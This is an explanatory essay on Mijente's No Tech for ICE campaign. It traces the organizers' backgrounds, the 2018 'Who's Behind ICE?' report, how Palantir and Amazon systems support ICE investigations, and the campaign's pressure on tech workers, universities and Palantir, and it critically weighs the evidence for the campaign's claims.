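# Jacinta González, Marisa Franco and Mijente's No Tech for ICE campaign

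## Who Mijente's organizers are and how the campaign began

No Tech for ICE is a campaign against companies that sell data, software and cloud computing to US immigration enforcement. Mijente, a national network of Latinx (a gender-neutral form of Latino and Latina) organizers, has run it since 2018. Its prominent figures in the first years were Marisa Franco, Mijente's co-founder and executive director, and Jacinta González, who led the campaign after organizing day laborers in New Orleans and communities near a mine in northern Mexico. They hold that deportation now depends on private technology, so people who want to stop deportations should pressure the sellers as well as the government.

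### The agencies, the brokers and the sanctuary cities

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports immigrants inside the country. The government created it in 2003 as part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), after the attacks of September 11. DHS also includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which works at the border. People often confuse the two agencies. In June 2018, crowds across the country held "Abolish ICE" signs to protest the separation of migrant children from their parents, but CBP carried out the separations, according to *Abolish ICE*, an October 2018 essay in The New York Review of Books.

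ICE has two main branches. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) handles criminal investigations, and Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) handles detention and deportation. In 2018 ERO received $4.1 billion of ICE's $7.1 billion budget, which was more than Congress had given the whole agency in 2004, according to LexisNexis (2018), a legal publisher and data company that Mijente has named as a supplier to ICE. The split matters because a company that sells to HSI can describe its customer as a criminal investigator rather than a deportation force. González rejected that defense in a 2019 interview with Vice, *Activists Explain How Palantir's Tech Is Used in ICE Raids*, saying that many workers whom ICE seizes in workplace raids would count as "criminals" only because prosecutors had charged them with working without documents.

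A data broker is a company that gathers personal records from many sources and sells access to them. González said on Democracy Now! (2018) that immigration agents get information from private sources, including medical bills, company records and phone bills, and use it to go door to door.

Sanctuary policies are state or local rules that limit cooperation or information sharing with ICE. In a University of Washington thesis, Tseng summarizes supporters' argument that residents stop trusting the police once the police take part in immigration enforcement, and that public safety suffers. Lawyers have no settled criteria for the term, according to *Designing Sanctuary*, a Michigan Law Review article, and a city's promises can be quite narrow.

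Several of Mijente's founders worked in Chicago. The Intercept's *Caught in a Gang Dragnet and Detained by ICE* (2018) traces the city's policy on immigration enforcement to 1985, when Mayor Harold Washington told city officials not to ask about citizenship or help investigate it unless federal law required them to. The city council wrote this into an ordinance in 2006. In 2012 Mayor Rahm Emanuel extended it so that the city would no longer hold people for federal agents over suspected immigration offenses unless they had an outstanding criminal warrant, a felony conviction or pending felony charges, or the police had identified them as gang members.

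### Franco, #Not1More and the founding of Mijente

Franco is from Arizona, where she began organizing in high school. According to the Women's Media Center's *Marisa Franco* page, she worked for five years at People Organized to Win Employment Rights in San Francisco, was lead organizer at the Right to the City Alliance in New York, and helped form the National Domestic Workers Alliance. She then became campaign director at the National Day Laborer Organizing Network, where she helped lead the fight against SB 1070, Arizona's 2010 law directing police to check the immigration status of people they stopped and suspected of being in the country unlawfully. In 2012 she organized the "No Papers No Fear" bus tour, which crossed the South on its way to the Democratic National Convention.

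The SB 1070 fight led into #Not1More, a campaign to get President Obama to stop deportations, which Franco was directing by 2013. National immigration groups were then asking supporters to wait for Congress to pass comprehensive reform, but Franco and her colleagues did not believe it would pass. "We knew our safety wouldn't happen through Congress," she told The New York Review of Books, adding that even a successful bill would not have protected them from Joe Arpaio, then the sheriff of Maricopa County, Arizona. *A grassroots history from #Not1More to #AbolishICE*, by three participants, Unzueta, Mora Villalpando and Cházaro, dates the campaign's emergence to 2014 and describes it as a direct challenge to the strategy of lobbying Congress while taking care not to anger the president.

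Mijente came out of that campaign. In the launch press release, *Founding Convening of New National Latinx* Organization to Take Place in Chicago*, Chavez (2015) promised that the new group would become the institutional home of #Not1More and quoted Franco as saying that its founders refused to be treated any longer as "captive voters and single issue communities." Close to 200 people met in Chicago on December 12 and 13, 2015. The name plays on *mi gente*, "my people", and the official explanation of the misspelling, repeated for the group's tenth anniversary, is that the J stands for justice (Mijente, 2025). Franco's co-founders included Tania Unzueta, who became the group's policy and legal director, and the Chicago organizer Reyna Wences.

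When Bobadilla (2016) asked Franco in *The Feministing Five* what Mijente would do, Franco said it would continue #Not1More, support efforts to change the criminal justice system, and hold meetups around the country. Mijente's early plans did not involve technology companies.

### González before the campaign

Before Mijente, González worked mostly as a local organizer. From 2007 to 2014 she was lead organizer of the Congress of Day Laborers, part of the New Orleans Workers' Center for Racial Justice. According to her biography at MediaJustice, which she later joined, she helped build a base of day laborers and undocumented families who organized against deportations in the years after Hurricane Katrina. She then moved to PODER, a group in Mexico, where she organized committees of residents along the Río Sonora against water contamination by the mining industry. She had therefore already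 taken on a large company over harm to people who were neither its customers nor its employees, roughly the position of immigrants whose data ICE buys.

González joined Mijente as field director in February 2016. In her introductory statement, later reprinted by the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (2020), she spoke of billions of dollars going into police, surveillance, prisons and deportation. This was two years before the campaign, and she raised surveillance as an item of public spending without mentioning the vendors.

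### The arrests in sanctuary cities

In *The Fight Against Big Tech’s Impact on Deportations*, Batista (2025) gives Mijente's own brief account of how the campaign began. Batista writes that Mijente noticed ICE picking people up in sanctuary cities, and that the information behind the arrests "seemed to come from the City and county." When the group looked further, it found technology companies and third-party brokers between the local governments and ICE. Batista wrote this seven years after the launch and does not say which arrests first raised the suspicion.

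The best-documented candidate is the arrest of Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, a Guatemalan body-shop worker in Chicago. ICE agents took him from his home in March 2017 during an anti-gang operation. Contact with local police did not trigger the arrest that day, but Chicago police had already entered him in their gang database twice. They first added him in 2015 after finding him outside a neighbor's house in what they considered gang territory, and did so again in 2016 after a traffic stop. The entries listed him in two rival gangs. He spent ten months in detention, and in a settlement the police department admitted it could not verify that he belonged to any gang.

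How ICE learned of Catalan-Ramirez is in dispute. He alleged that an ICE agent had mentioned a tip from the Chicago police. The police denied this to The Intercept and said they do not communicate with ICE about the database; ICE declined to comment. Mijente joined two Chicago groups, Organized Communities Against Deportations and Black Youth Project 100, and researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago to find out more. According to Truthout's *To Create True Sanctuary Cities, We Must End Racist Policing*, they concluded that the gang listing had made him a target and that ICE had used the database to find his home address. It also reports that police had labeled nearly 65,000 Chicagoans as gang-affiliated. More than 95 percent of them were Black or Latinx, and about two-thirds had no arrest record involving violence or weapons.

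This is fairly good evidence that police data reached ICE in a city that said it was not sharing any. It is much weaker evidence about technology companies, since nothing in the case shows that a private vendor passed the record from one agency to the other. *The Paradox of Sanctuary*, a scholarly study of Chicago that opens with Catalan-Ramirez, instead blames the exceptions in the sanctuary policy itself. The policy expands immigrants' rights in general, but the exceptions leave supposed criminals and gang members exposed. On that reading, the remedy is a better ordinance, and Mijente was pursuing one. In 2017 Unzueta pressed the mayor's office to remove the exceptions, and an official wrote back that the city could not discuss amendments while it was suing the Trump administration over sanctuary funding.

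Evidence for the part of the origin story about private companies came later. Batista points to *Sabotaging Sanctuary*, a report by Mijente and the Colorado Immigrant Rights Coalition about VINE, a jail alert system. According to the report, ICE had contracts with data brokers that gave it jail-booking data from VINE in real time, in a state whose laws were meant to keep police and immigration enforcement apart. ICE could get this data without a call from a sheriff's deputy. Sanctuary laws usually restrict public employees, so they can easily fail to cover a company that already holds a copy of the records.

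Unzueta described a similar gap in Cook County, which includes Chicago, at an unofficial congressional hearing in July 2026 (*Witness Testimony*, 2026). The county limited information sharing with ICE in 2011, but it also had a contract with Appriss, a company that notifies survivors of domestic violence. Mijente found language in the contract that allowed data sharing with ICE. Unzueta said the group spent six years uncovering this. The contract language shows that data could flow to ICE, but it doesn't show that the data led to a particular arrest.

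Some support for Mijente's account comes from outside the campaign. In October 2019, the New York Times Magazine published the journalist McKenzie Funk's investigation of how ICE used personal data to find longtime residents of a peninsula in Washington State. According to CJR's *The more American your life is, the more vulnerable you become* (2019), ICE blamed sanctuary policy for these residents' exposure. Mijente's account is similar but reverses the blame, since both sides connect the limits on local cooperation with ICE's use of data from elsewhere.

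### What the organizers carried over

Before Mijente existed, Franco set out her ideas about campaigning in an essay with B. Loewe and Unzueta. "How We Make Change Is Changing" uses #Not1More as its case and compares organizing to open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and alter. They advise campaigners to replace multi-year strategic plans with a first plan that leaves room to experiment. "Even failure and error provide key information that informs recalibration," they write in a passage reproduced in Weaver (2015), *The Changing Face of Making Change*. A summary of the method by Mobilisation Lab, which interviewed Franco, adds that such a campaign needs a clear purpose and a problem that matters to enough people, and should leave local decisions to local leaders. No Tech for ICE has followed much of this advice. It offers toolkits that students and local groups can use on their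 own, and its demand that a company end its contract is simple enough to apply to any company.

It also kept #Not1More's habit of naming a target, which in the earlier campaign had been Obama, who could act without Congress. Mijente explained its choice of Amazon in an October 2018 post that Latino Rebels' *Who's Behind Ice* (2018) republished. It argued that Amazon had the largest role of any technology company and made billions from the contracts, but also depended on consumers, millions of them Latinx, and had a brand to protect. #Not1More could press a president through voters and allies, whereas a company that earns most of its money elsewhere may give up a government contract to avoid trouble. The argument is weaker for a company such as Palantir, a data-analysis firm that does not sell to the public, and there Mijente looked instead to employees and the students the company hoped to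 hire.

#Not1More's practice of putting affected people in front was harder to carry over to No Tech for ICE. Unzueta and her co-authors credit #Not1More to poor and working-class undocumented people, many of them with criminal records or in detention, who demanded an end to their own deportations. Mijente continued this approach in 2018 with its "Chinga La Migra" tour (roughly, "fuck immigration enforcement"), which the activist Alejandra Pablos joined shortly after her release from detention. But people arrested by ICE usually have no way of knowing which database led agents to them. Catalan-Ramirez learned of his gang listing only after ICE had detained him. In the Vice interview, it was González who told the story of Maria, a mother of three whom ICE had arrested in the Mississippi workplace raids of August 2019 and was still holding in Louisiana, and who tied the arrest to Palantir's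 software.

That is probably why research has a larger place in No Tech for ICE than it had in #Not1More. A person can testify to a raid, but it takes procurement records and contracts to connect the raid to a vendor. The Chicago coalition had already worked this way. Gomberg-Munoz and Wences, in *Fight For The City*, describe a community campaign there to identify, track and stop data sharing between local police and federal immigration officials, with the research as part of the organizing. (Wences is the Mijente co-founder, so the article is partly a participant's account.)

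### Aims, methods and who did what

The campaign's website lists five kinds of work by Mijente: exposing technology's role in criminal justice and immigration enforcement, teaching communities how to protect themselves, taking direct action against companies, organizing with tech workers and students, and demanding that particular companies stop collaborating with the agencies. The campaign objects to policing and military work as well as deportation, and its long-term goal is a "surveillance-free future."

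The campaign always aimed to do more than end contracts. González told Vice that the bigger fight was about ICE itself, and that the country could have an immigration system without a police force to find and deport people. Mijente's 2018 platform called for an end to deportations and all immigration detention, the repeal of laws that criminalize migration, and the defunding of the Border Patrol. Franco described dismantling ICE as "a long-term goal that can happen in stages." A canceled contract would meet the campaign's immediate demand but might not reduce deportations, so a reader could judge the campaign by either measure.

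Franco ran Mijente and spoke for its wider politics. González led No Tech for ICE as a senior campaign organizer, according to a 2020 biography on The Centre for Investigative Journalism's *Jacinta Gonzalez* page. Mijente's legal partners at the start were the Immigrant Defense Project and the National Immigration Project of the National Lawyers Guild. The three groups commissioned the campaign's founding report, "Who's Behind ICE?", from the research firm Empower LLC, as Corbett (2018) noted in *Tech Companies Are Profiting Off ICE Deportations, Report Shows* when the report came out.

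Several of these people had worked together before. Paromita Shah, who co-wrote the report and was then associate director of the National Immigration Project, had written a Guardian opinion piece with Franco in November 2015 about the lack of oversight at DHS. In 2019 Shah co-founded Just Futures Law, a legal nonprofit specializing in surveillance and data, in response, she says, to a call from immigrant rights organizers. Its deputy director, Julie Mao, had been an attorney at the New Orleans Workers' Center for Racial Justice, where González had spent seven years organizing day laborers.

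## The 2018 report and the claim that tech companies are the "backbone" of deportation

"Who's Behind ICE?" came out on October 23, 2018. It opens with a political argument and list of demands by Mijente and its two legal partners, followed by a separate study by Empower LLC that is longer and drier. Axios' *Amazon, Palantir play "key" role in immigration enforcement* (2018) describes the three groups as the study's backers, but a notice before the study names the Ford Foundation as Empower's client and the groups as the intended users. Empower finished the study on August 23, 2018, so its figures are current as of that summer.

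Empower worked mainly from government and corporate records: contracts, lobbying filings, agreements between agencies, congressional transcripts, and DHS's published privacy assessments of its own databases. These are good sources for who sells what to whom, but Empower lists no arrest or deportation files among its sources. The groups seem to have recognized this gap. In their recommendations, they urge other advocates to learn how tools like Palantir's work on the ground and what new surveillance they make possible.

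### What Empower found

Investigative Case Management (ICM) is the Palantir system in which ICE investigators build and search case files. It replaced ICE's part of a system dating from 1987. DHS hired the defense contractor Raytheon in 2011 to update the old system, and in February 2014 officials explained to a House committee how ICE had wasted some $60 million. Palantir signed its contract for ICM in September 2014. It was already supplying HSI with the software behind FALCON, a set of tools for searching data, handling tips and mapping links between people and places.

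Empower also examined Palantir's role in local policing. California agencies had spent over $50 million on Palantir's products since 2009, mostly from DHS grants. In 2014 the Sacramento County sheriff's department sought an exemption from competitive bidding to buy Palantir software, arguing that the state's other intelligence centers already used it and that its own center needed it to stay connected to them. This is some of the report's best evidence of dependence on Palantir, although it concerns a county sheriff rather than ICE.

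Amazon provided hosting through Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. ICE was moving ICM onto AWS. AWS also held a backup of the DHS biometric database, with nearly 230 million identities, and hosted the core systems of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that handles applications for visas and citizenship.

Mark Schwartz is Empower's clearest example of staff moving between government and industry. As chief information officer of USCIS from 2010 to 2017, he oversaw the agency's move to AWS, then left for a job at AWS. His successor, Bill McElhaney, had directed systems development at ICE until 2011 and later became a partner at IntegrityOne, a contractor helping to move ICM to Amazon's cloud. Empower pieced together these career histories largely from LinkedIn profiles and press reports. They show that the same people worked for the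 government and its contractors, but not that anyone traded a contract for a job. The evidence of ties to Amazon is strongest for USCIS, which does not carry out enforcement operations in the field.

MIT Technology Review, which covered the report on the day it came out, wrote that the political committees of Amazon, Microsoft and EMC gave over $250,000 to the two sponsors of a 2014 law on federal technology purchasing. Empower's own figure for those two sponsors is at least $151,000, and the total exceeds $250,000 only when six other members of Congress are included.

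### Where the word "backbone" comes from

In their opening pages, the groups write that Amazon and Palantir "have secured a role as the backbone" for the federal immigration and law enforcement dragnet. Empower concluded more mildly that recent changes at ICE had "heightened the importance" of the two companies. MIT Technology Review used "backbone" mainly for Amazon, which it described as no less central than Palantir in providing "backbone infrastructure" for many ICE and DHS programs.

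The next day, October 24, González told Democracy Now! that Palantir "is basically creating the backbone of ICE." She explained that ICE used the case management system to track immigrants, surveil them and finally organize their deportation. Chavez (2019) posted the report's opening pages on Mijente's website as *New Report Exposes Tech & Data Companies Behind ICE*. The page is dated October 23, 2019, so its use of "backbone" is easy to mistake for a new one a year later. Franco is not the source of any of these uses, nor of a later one by Batista, who by August 2025 was writing of a "digital backbone" for raids, detentions and deportations and had extended the term from two companies to tech companies and data brokers generally.

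In the same interview, González went a little beyond Empower's research by describing contracts aimed at sharing Mexican voter records. Empower had written only that data from Mexico's electoral institute might eventually become involved.

"Backbone" can mean that ICE uses these products, that they are important to its work, or that it could not operate without them. Campaigners have asserted all three. The report's opening pages apply the strongest version to computing, stating that ICE "cannot develop or operate its massive information systems" without the industry. That is probably true, but it would be true of most large agencies. The Immigrant Defense Project's flyer *Amazon* goes further, claiming that ICE "cannot wage its war against immigrants" without infrastructure from such companies.

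González's own wording varied. In July 2019, she said of workers detained in raids that "it's all because of Palantir's FALCON and ICM product" (WNYC, *Data Company Directly Powers Immigration Raids in Workplace*, 2019). The following March, she made a more careful claim about degree, which is much easier to defend. In *When technology facilitates ICE raids that violate rights, who is responsible?* (González, 2020), she wrote that without technology like Palantir's, ICE would likely arrest and deport "far fewer people," in a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted.

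### From a database record to an arrest

According to Empower, police agencies exchange ordinary records, such as drivers' files from state motor vehicle offices, through Nlets, a network that the states own. Nlets supplies information to the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that ICE agents can search from inside ICM. ICM also receives records from commercial data sellers and from other ICE and CBP systems.

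ICE had a $22.7 million contract with a reseller, Four Points Technology, to host ICM on AWS. MIT Technology Review, citing the report's authors, instead describes Palantir paying Amazon about $600,000 a month. Both accounts could be right, since Palantir had also moved its own servers to AWS. In either case, Amazon stores the data and runs the servers, and ICE decides whom to look for.

An agent then opens a case. Amnesty International's *Failing to Do Right* (2020) explains that ICM keeps an investigation's documents in one electronic file and lets the agent link a record to several investigations. The agent can also use FALCON Search and Analysis, which indexes data from other government systems and displays relationships between people, organizations and places. A search might find an address, an employer or a relative. The agent can use this information to seek a warrant or go to the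 door, and can use the phone version, FALCON mobile, to search for people they meet there.

ERO manages civil immigration cases in its own system, the Enforcement Integrated Database, which is run by another contractor, Dev Technology. The database connects to ICM, so the branches can share information, but the main deportation file is not a Palantir product. Most of this account relies on official descriptions of what the systems can do. MIT Technology Review noted that little was known in 2018 about how extensively ICE used ICM.

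### What the numbers measure

The report's opening pages put data management at about 10 percent of a $44 billion DHS budget, and Democracy Now! repeated the figure on air. That figure does not match Empower's chapter on spending, which lists $6.8 billion for information technology in fiscal year 2019, or 9.4 percent of the department's budget. That percentage implies a budget of about $72 billion. The groups appear to have taken a percentage of the larger budget and applied it to the smaller one.

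The term "data management" is also loose, because Empower counted all information technology across DHS, including the Coast Guard and the airport screeners. ICE, CBP and USCIS accounted for 42.6 percent of the total, and projects shared by the whole department for another 28.6 percent. Empower found only $141.62 million budgeted for cloud services. It printed this as 0.2 percent of the technology budget, but the correct figure is about 2 percent. Empower warned that the cloud figure was too low, because some systems do not report cloud spending separately.

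González told MIT Technology Review that technology contracts "form a huge part of ICE's budget." Empower's figures barely support this. ICE's two major technology investments, ICM and a system for tracking foreign students, came to about $70 million for fiscal 2019. That is around 1 percent of the $7.1 billion ICE received the year before, although ICE also had many smaller technology contracts. But even a cheap program can be important if it shapes many arrests.

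The $51 million Palantir contract that Corbett cited is the agreement to build ICM. Empower puts it at $53.1 million, and Axios' *Report blasts Palantir for ICE work, Trump ties* (2019) gives the same figure in round numbers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025) gives $41 million for the original award, so the total probably grew as ICE added work. FALCON was a separate contract, worth $42 million by 2019. The ICM money averages roughly $10.6 million a year over the five years to the contract's renewal date in September 2019, and Palantir was one of seven contractors on the project. The sum shows a substantial business relationship, but not how many of the people ICE deported had first appeared in an ICM search.

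The comparison of Amazon's 204 FedRAMP authorizations with Google's 27 is the most misleading of the three figures. A FedRAMP authorization is a federal security approval that lets an agency use a cloud service. The count covers the whole government, so an approval at the disaster agency FEMA counts the same as one at ICE. González cited the comparison on Democracy Now! as evidence that Amazon was monopolizing the business, but the report's opening pages list 150 authorizations for Microsoft. Elsewhere in the report, Empower lists 174 for Amazon and 132 for Microsoft.

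Empower's list of approvals within DHS has three entries for Amazon, none of them at ICE. Empower points out that the list is incomplete, since it also omits USCIS, which certainly used AWS. MIT Technology Review reported a figure more useful to the campaign. Amazon held 62 percent of the highest-level authorizations, which systems holding law enforcement data usually need. Even that figure only measures who may store sensitive files, not what agents do with them.

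### The Mississippi raids

On August 7, 2019, more than 600 ICE agents went to seven chicken-processing plants in Mississippi and arrested about 680 people. It was the largest ICE raid in over a decade, according to Truthout's *How a Tech Firm Helped Power One of the Largest Workplace Raids*. Two months later Mijente announced that investigators had used Palantir's software.

The evidence combines two documents. One is an affidavit in which an HSI agent, seeking a court's permission to search Koch Foods, one of the companies raided, wrote that the Jackson office had received "numerous HSI Tip Line leads" about Koch hiring people without work authorization. The passage, as Truthout quotes it, does not mention Palantir. The other is ICE's own privacy assessment of FALCON Tipline, which *Palantir's technology used in Mississippi raids where 680 were arrested* (Chavez, 2019) quotes at length.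 According to the assessment, an HSI specialist enters each tip into FALCON Tipline, then searches FALCON Search and Analysis and other databases for related information, such as whether the person named is already under investigation.

The inference is sound. If HSI followed its published procedure, the Koch tips went through Palantir's software. The agent relied on those tips to argue probable cause, but how much the software contributed is much less clear. According to the Associated Press, investigators also had confidential informants inside the plants and data from electronic ankle monitors that some workers wore because of earlier immigration violations. The affidavit doesn't support Truthout's claim that Palantir's technology was "integral" to the investigation. Immigration agents received tips by telephone long before FALCON existed, and the informants and ankle monitors might have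 been enough for a warrant.

González took the stronger view in her interview with Vice that autumn. Asked whether Palantir's technology made ICE's data-driven targeting possible, she said yes, because "all of the data is being connected." She was more guarded elsewhere, saying there was no evidence that ICE had deliberately chosen the first day of school and no "smoking gun" linking Palantir to retaliation against organizers. She also said that data, technology and political will were all increasing together under Trump. If so, it is hard to say how much of any increase in arrests came from the software.

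The evidence from New York is more direct because it ties an instruction to use a Palantir product to a specific set of raids. WNYC obtained emails in which an ICE supervisor preparing a workplace operation told team leaders to use Palantir's FALCON mobile to send the command center information about people they met in the stores. In January 2018, two days after the planned briefing, ICE raided nearly a hundred 7-Eleven stores nationwide, at least sixteen of them in the city. Two former HSI officials also told WNYC why agents valued the software. Claude Arnold, who had worked in Los Angeles, said it was "just amazing" how it linked people by a phone number or an address.

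### "We do not work for E.R.O."

Palantir responded that it served HSI's criminal investigators, not ERO's deportation officers. "We do not work for E.R.O.," the company told The New York Times in December 2018. A product manager, Ryan Beiermeister, made the same distinction at a conference a year later, according to *Controversial Startup Palantir Denies Assisting ICE With Family Separations* (Pressman, 2019). Palantir (2020) went further in a January 2020 letter, stating that HSI "does not play a role in either border or interior detention and deportation." Palantir (2022) still distinguished between the two branches in another letter two years later.

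Some of this is correct. The contracts were with HSI, and Palantir did not supply ERO's main case system. Palantir also had no contract at the time with CBP, the agency that separated families at the border.

But ERO also used ICM, according to a June 2016 DHS privacy assessment that Empower cites. ERO managed immigration cases for criminal prosecution in the system and searched it for information to support civil enforcement. The assessment was public two and a half years before Palantir's statement to the Times.

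A May 2017 planning document shows the two branches working together. Mijente was the first to notice the document's bearing on Palantir's defense, according to The Intercept's *Peter Thiel's Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children* (2019). The plan, which ICE called "a joint effort of ERO and HSI," targeted relatives who had allegedly paid smugglers to bring children across the border. ICE recommended that agents record each unaccompanied child in ICM. If they learned enough about a parent or other relative, they were to send a new case through ICM to a team of HSI agents and ERO deportation officers in that person's area. The team could seek charges against the relatives and arrest anyone it encountered who was in the country unlawfully.

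ICE told The Intercept that the operation led to 443 arrests, of which 35 were criminal, and to 38 prosecutions for smuggling or illegal reentry. So more than nine in ten arrests were for civil immigration violations. Mijente overstated even this. In its announcement, Chavez (2019), in *Palantir Played Key Role in Arresting Families for Deportation, Document Shows*, wrote that ICE had arrested all 443 "solely for being undocumented." (Batista later credited the finding to the 2018 report, but it came from these documents, released in 2019.)

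González replied to Palantir that HSI's criminal cases were often against the workers themselves, an argument that did not depend on ERO. WNYC's figures support her claim. In the year from October 2017, workplace raids led to 1,525 civil immigration arrests, up from 172 the year before. They also led to over 700 criminal arrests, but most of the people charged were undocumented workers, not their employers. In Mississippi, deportation officers and HSI agents made the arrests side by side while serving criminal search warrants (Aleaziz, 2019, *Massive ICE Raids in Mississippi "For Show" to "Send a Message"*).

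Palantir was therefore right about who signed the contract but wrong about what the software was used for in practice. By April 2025, the company was using an internal page to explain to staff why it was helping ICE build a system for locating people to deport. 404 Media published the page in full in *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*.

### Could ICE deport people without these companies?

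This part of the "backbone" claim has the least support. ICE removed more than half a million people through one jail-based program between fiscal years 2010 and 2013, according to a source cited in American Dragnet's *ICE built its surveillance dragnet by amassing data*. All of those removals came before Palantir signed the ICM contract, which shows that ICE could deport people in very large numbers without ICM. They do not show that it could do so without technology, since it was also introducing automatic fingerprint checks in jails during those years.

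A more modest version of the "backbone" claim holds up. WIRED's *All the Ways Big Tech Fuels ICE and CBP* (2026) concludes that without the big companies' products, the computing behind immigration enforcement "would bear little resemblance to its current form." That leaves open whether ICE would deport fewer people or would buy from someone else. The closest thing to a test is the failed Raytheon project. ICE kept using its 1987 system in the meantime, then hired Palantir.

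## Pressure on Palantir, tech workers, universities and data brokers, 2018 to 2024

If ICE could replace any one supplier, Mijente had to make the work unattractive to suppliers in general. Its organizers reasoned that tech companies need engineers willing to build the product and graduates willing to join them, and that most also have other customers to keep. If enough of those people objected, a contract could cost a company more than it brought in.

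### The case for organizing tech workers and students

In *Tech workers must unite to defeat America's deportation machine*, a July 2018 op-ed for The Guardian, Franco compared four companies that had faced protests that summer. Google had backed away from a Pentagon contract for AI to help drones track targets after 4,000 employees signed a petition and more than a dozen quit. Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon had not given in. More than 100 Microsoft employees had written to their chief executive about its ICE contract, and activists were delivering 300,000 signatures to its offices that day. All four companies had received bad press, so Franco concluded that the "magnitude and consistency" of pressure from Google's own staff had made the difference.

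That inference is reasonable, but it rests on very few cases, and the one success Franco cited concerned the military. She did not mention a closer example, the consulting firm McKinsey, whose withdrawal from ICE work had become public earlier that month. Science for the People, an activist group, attributes the withdrawal to pressure from McKinsey's workers.

Late that summer, Mijente took a giant cage on wheels to Burning Man, an arts festival in the Nevada desert that is popular with tech workers and executives. A Mijente spokesperson said the aim was to "start a conversation with these tech workers," according to The Hill's *Activists protest software company's ICE contract at Burning Man*. Visitors got free ice and fans printed with pictures of the chief executives of Palantir and Amazon and the question "Who's Behind ICE?", the title of the report that followed in October.

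Franco described the protest in an undated op-ed, *We Went to Burning Man to Tell Tech*. She mentions a raid "earlier this week" on a "tractor manufacturer," with more than 150 arrests. ICE arrested about that many people in a raid on a Texas trailer factory on August 28, 2018, so she almost certainly wrote the op-ed in the last days of August or the first days of September.

The op-ed disputes the companies' argument that ICE's work is legal and that political decisions are not theirs to make. Franco points to the punch-card systems IBM made for the Nazis and tells tech workers that "there is no neutral in times of rising authoritarianism." The IBM comparison shows that legality alone doesn't determine whether a company should take a job. It will not persuade someone who thinks ICE's ordinary work is legitimate, because it depends on the abuses being grave enough to make the supplier complicit.

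Franco also asked every tech worker in the country to speak out, including those at companies with no ICE contract. This is a stretch as a moral demand but makes more sense as strategy, since many of the Google employees she had praised in July did no work related to weapons.

González told Vice that organizing students made practical sense because companies like Palantir depend on new recruits for ideas and growth, and students everywhere were "outraged by what ICE is doing." A student who skips a job interview also risks much less than an employee who confronts an executive.

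### Protests, job fairs and Take Back Tech

In *Trump's War on Immigrants Wouldn't Be Possible Without Big Tech*, Rodriguez (2025) looks back on these years as a national organizer for the campaign. She counts demonstrations at 20 campus job fairs, which is Mijente's own figure, and describes "huge, sustained protests" at Palantir's headquarters in Palo Alto, California. Fortune (2020) confirms that activists protested outside the Palo Alto offices several times before the pandemic, but gives no crowd sizes.

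In 2018, some tech workers were already using the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt to turn down jobs at companies with ties to ICE. In May 2019, Mijente also publicized scholars' call for the University of California, Berkeley, to cut its ties with Palantir.

Other groups were protesting against the same companies, which makes Mijente's own effect hard to isolate. Movimiento Cosecha and Science for the People organized a protest in New York on July 31, 2018, where almost 100 people demonstrated against Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce. Ramirez (2018), in *On the march against tech company complicity*, linked the protest to Franco's idea of a "tech-immigrant alliance."

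Mijente brought the various groups together at gatherings called Take Back Tech. One, in San Jose around 2019, drew tech workers, attorneys, and privacy and immigrant rights organizers from across the country. They met to learn how ICE used data processing, identify the companies profiting from it and work out how to disrupt them. Cortes reported in OC Weekly that González described Palantir's case management system there as "Facebook for ICE." The software links people to one another, as Facebook does, but Facebook's users enter much of the information themselves.

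Cortes also explains why the organizers were turning from the government to its suppliers. Activists had tried to shame the Obama administration, but he thought this would fail with Trump because "human suffering is the point." Companies still had investors and staff who might object. Steven Renderos of MediaJustice recommended enlisting both, and the organizers had already persuaded some investors to put resolutions before Amazon's shareholder meetings. Mijente was still using the name Take Back Tech in June 2024, when it announced that year's event under the slogan "Exposing Harms, Reclaiming People Power."

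### Did the protests push Palantir to Denver?

Palantir moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Denver in August 2020. Rodriguez writes that Mijente believes its work was "part of what pushed" the company out of the Bay Area. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has given this claim some support.

Karp blamed the "increasing intolerance and monoculture" of Silicon Valley for the move, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Palantir moves headquarters to Denver*. In a television interview that May, he had said some protesters asked "really legitimate questions" and admitted that some of his favorite employees had resigned over the controversies. 5280, a Denver magazine, reports that Karp began railing against the monoculture after employees left over the ICE work.

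Karp's quarrel with Silicon Valley was about more than ICE. He had mocked Google's staff as "super-woke engineers" when Google gave up its Pentagon contract, and he objected to the backlash against companies that sell to defense and intelligence agencies. Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel had complained about Bay Area housing costs as early as 2013. Colorado was also recruiting the company, with a 31-page proposal that advertised the state as "purple," a place where conservatives and liberals found common ground. Sam Rascoff, a Palantir adviser who helped coordinate the expansion, cited Denver's "diversity of perspective."

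Palantir's headquarters move to Denver was rather small. The company appears to have kept its offices in downtown Palo Alto, and many employees still lived nearby, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (2020). The Denver office started with a staff in the "tens," out of about 2,400 employees worldwide. Protests continued in Denver, beginning with an "unwelcome party" at the new address. In February 2026, Palantir moved its headquarters again, to the Miami area, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

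Mijente's protests probably contributed to Palantir's decision to move to Denver, since Karp cited the hostile climate they had helped create. It is less clear how the move hurt Palantir or helped anyone facing deportation.

### What Palantir told investors, and what happened to the contracts

Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), the prospectus it filed before listing its shares, told investors that activists had criticized some of its customer relationships and "engaged in public protests at our properties," in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Palantir CEO rips Silicon Valley's values as the Peter Thiel backed company*. Palantir warned that such criticism could cause dissatisfaction among customers, investors and employees, which is close to the campaign's own theory. However, companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning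 does not show that the protests had done any damage.

Palantir also warned of the opposite risk, that appearing to yield to activists could damage its relationships with government customers. That was probably the greater danger. Palantir earned $345.5 million from federal contracts in 2019, according to 5280. The original ICM contract had averaged around $10.6 million a year, about 3 percent of that sum. Palantir could have afforded to lose that contract, but not its other government customers, who might have worried that a protest could cut off their access to its software.

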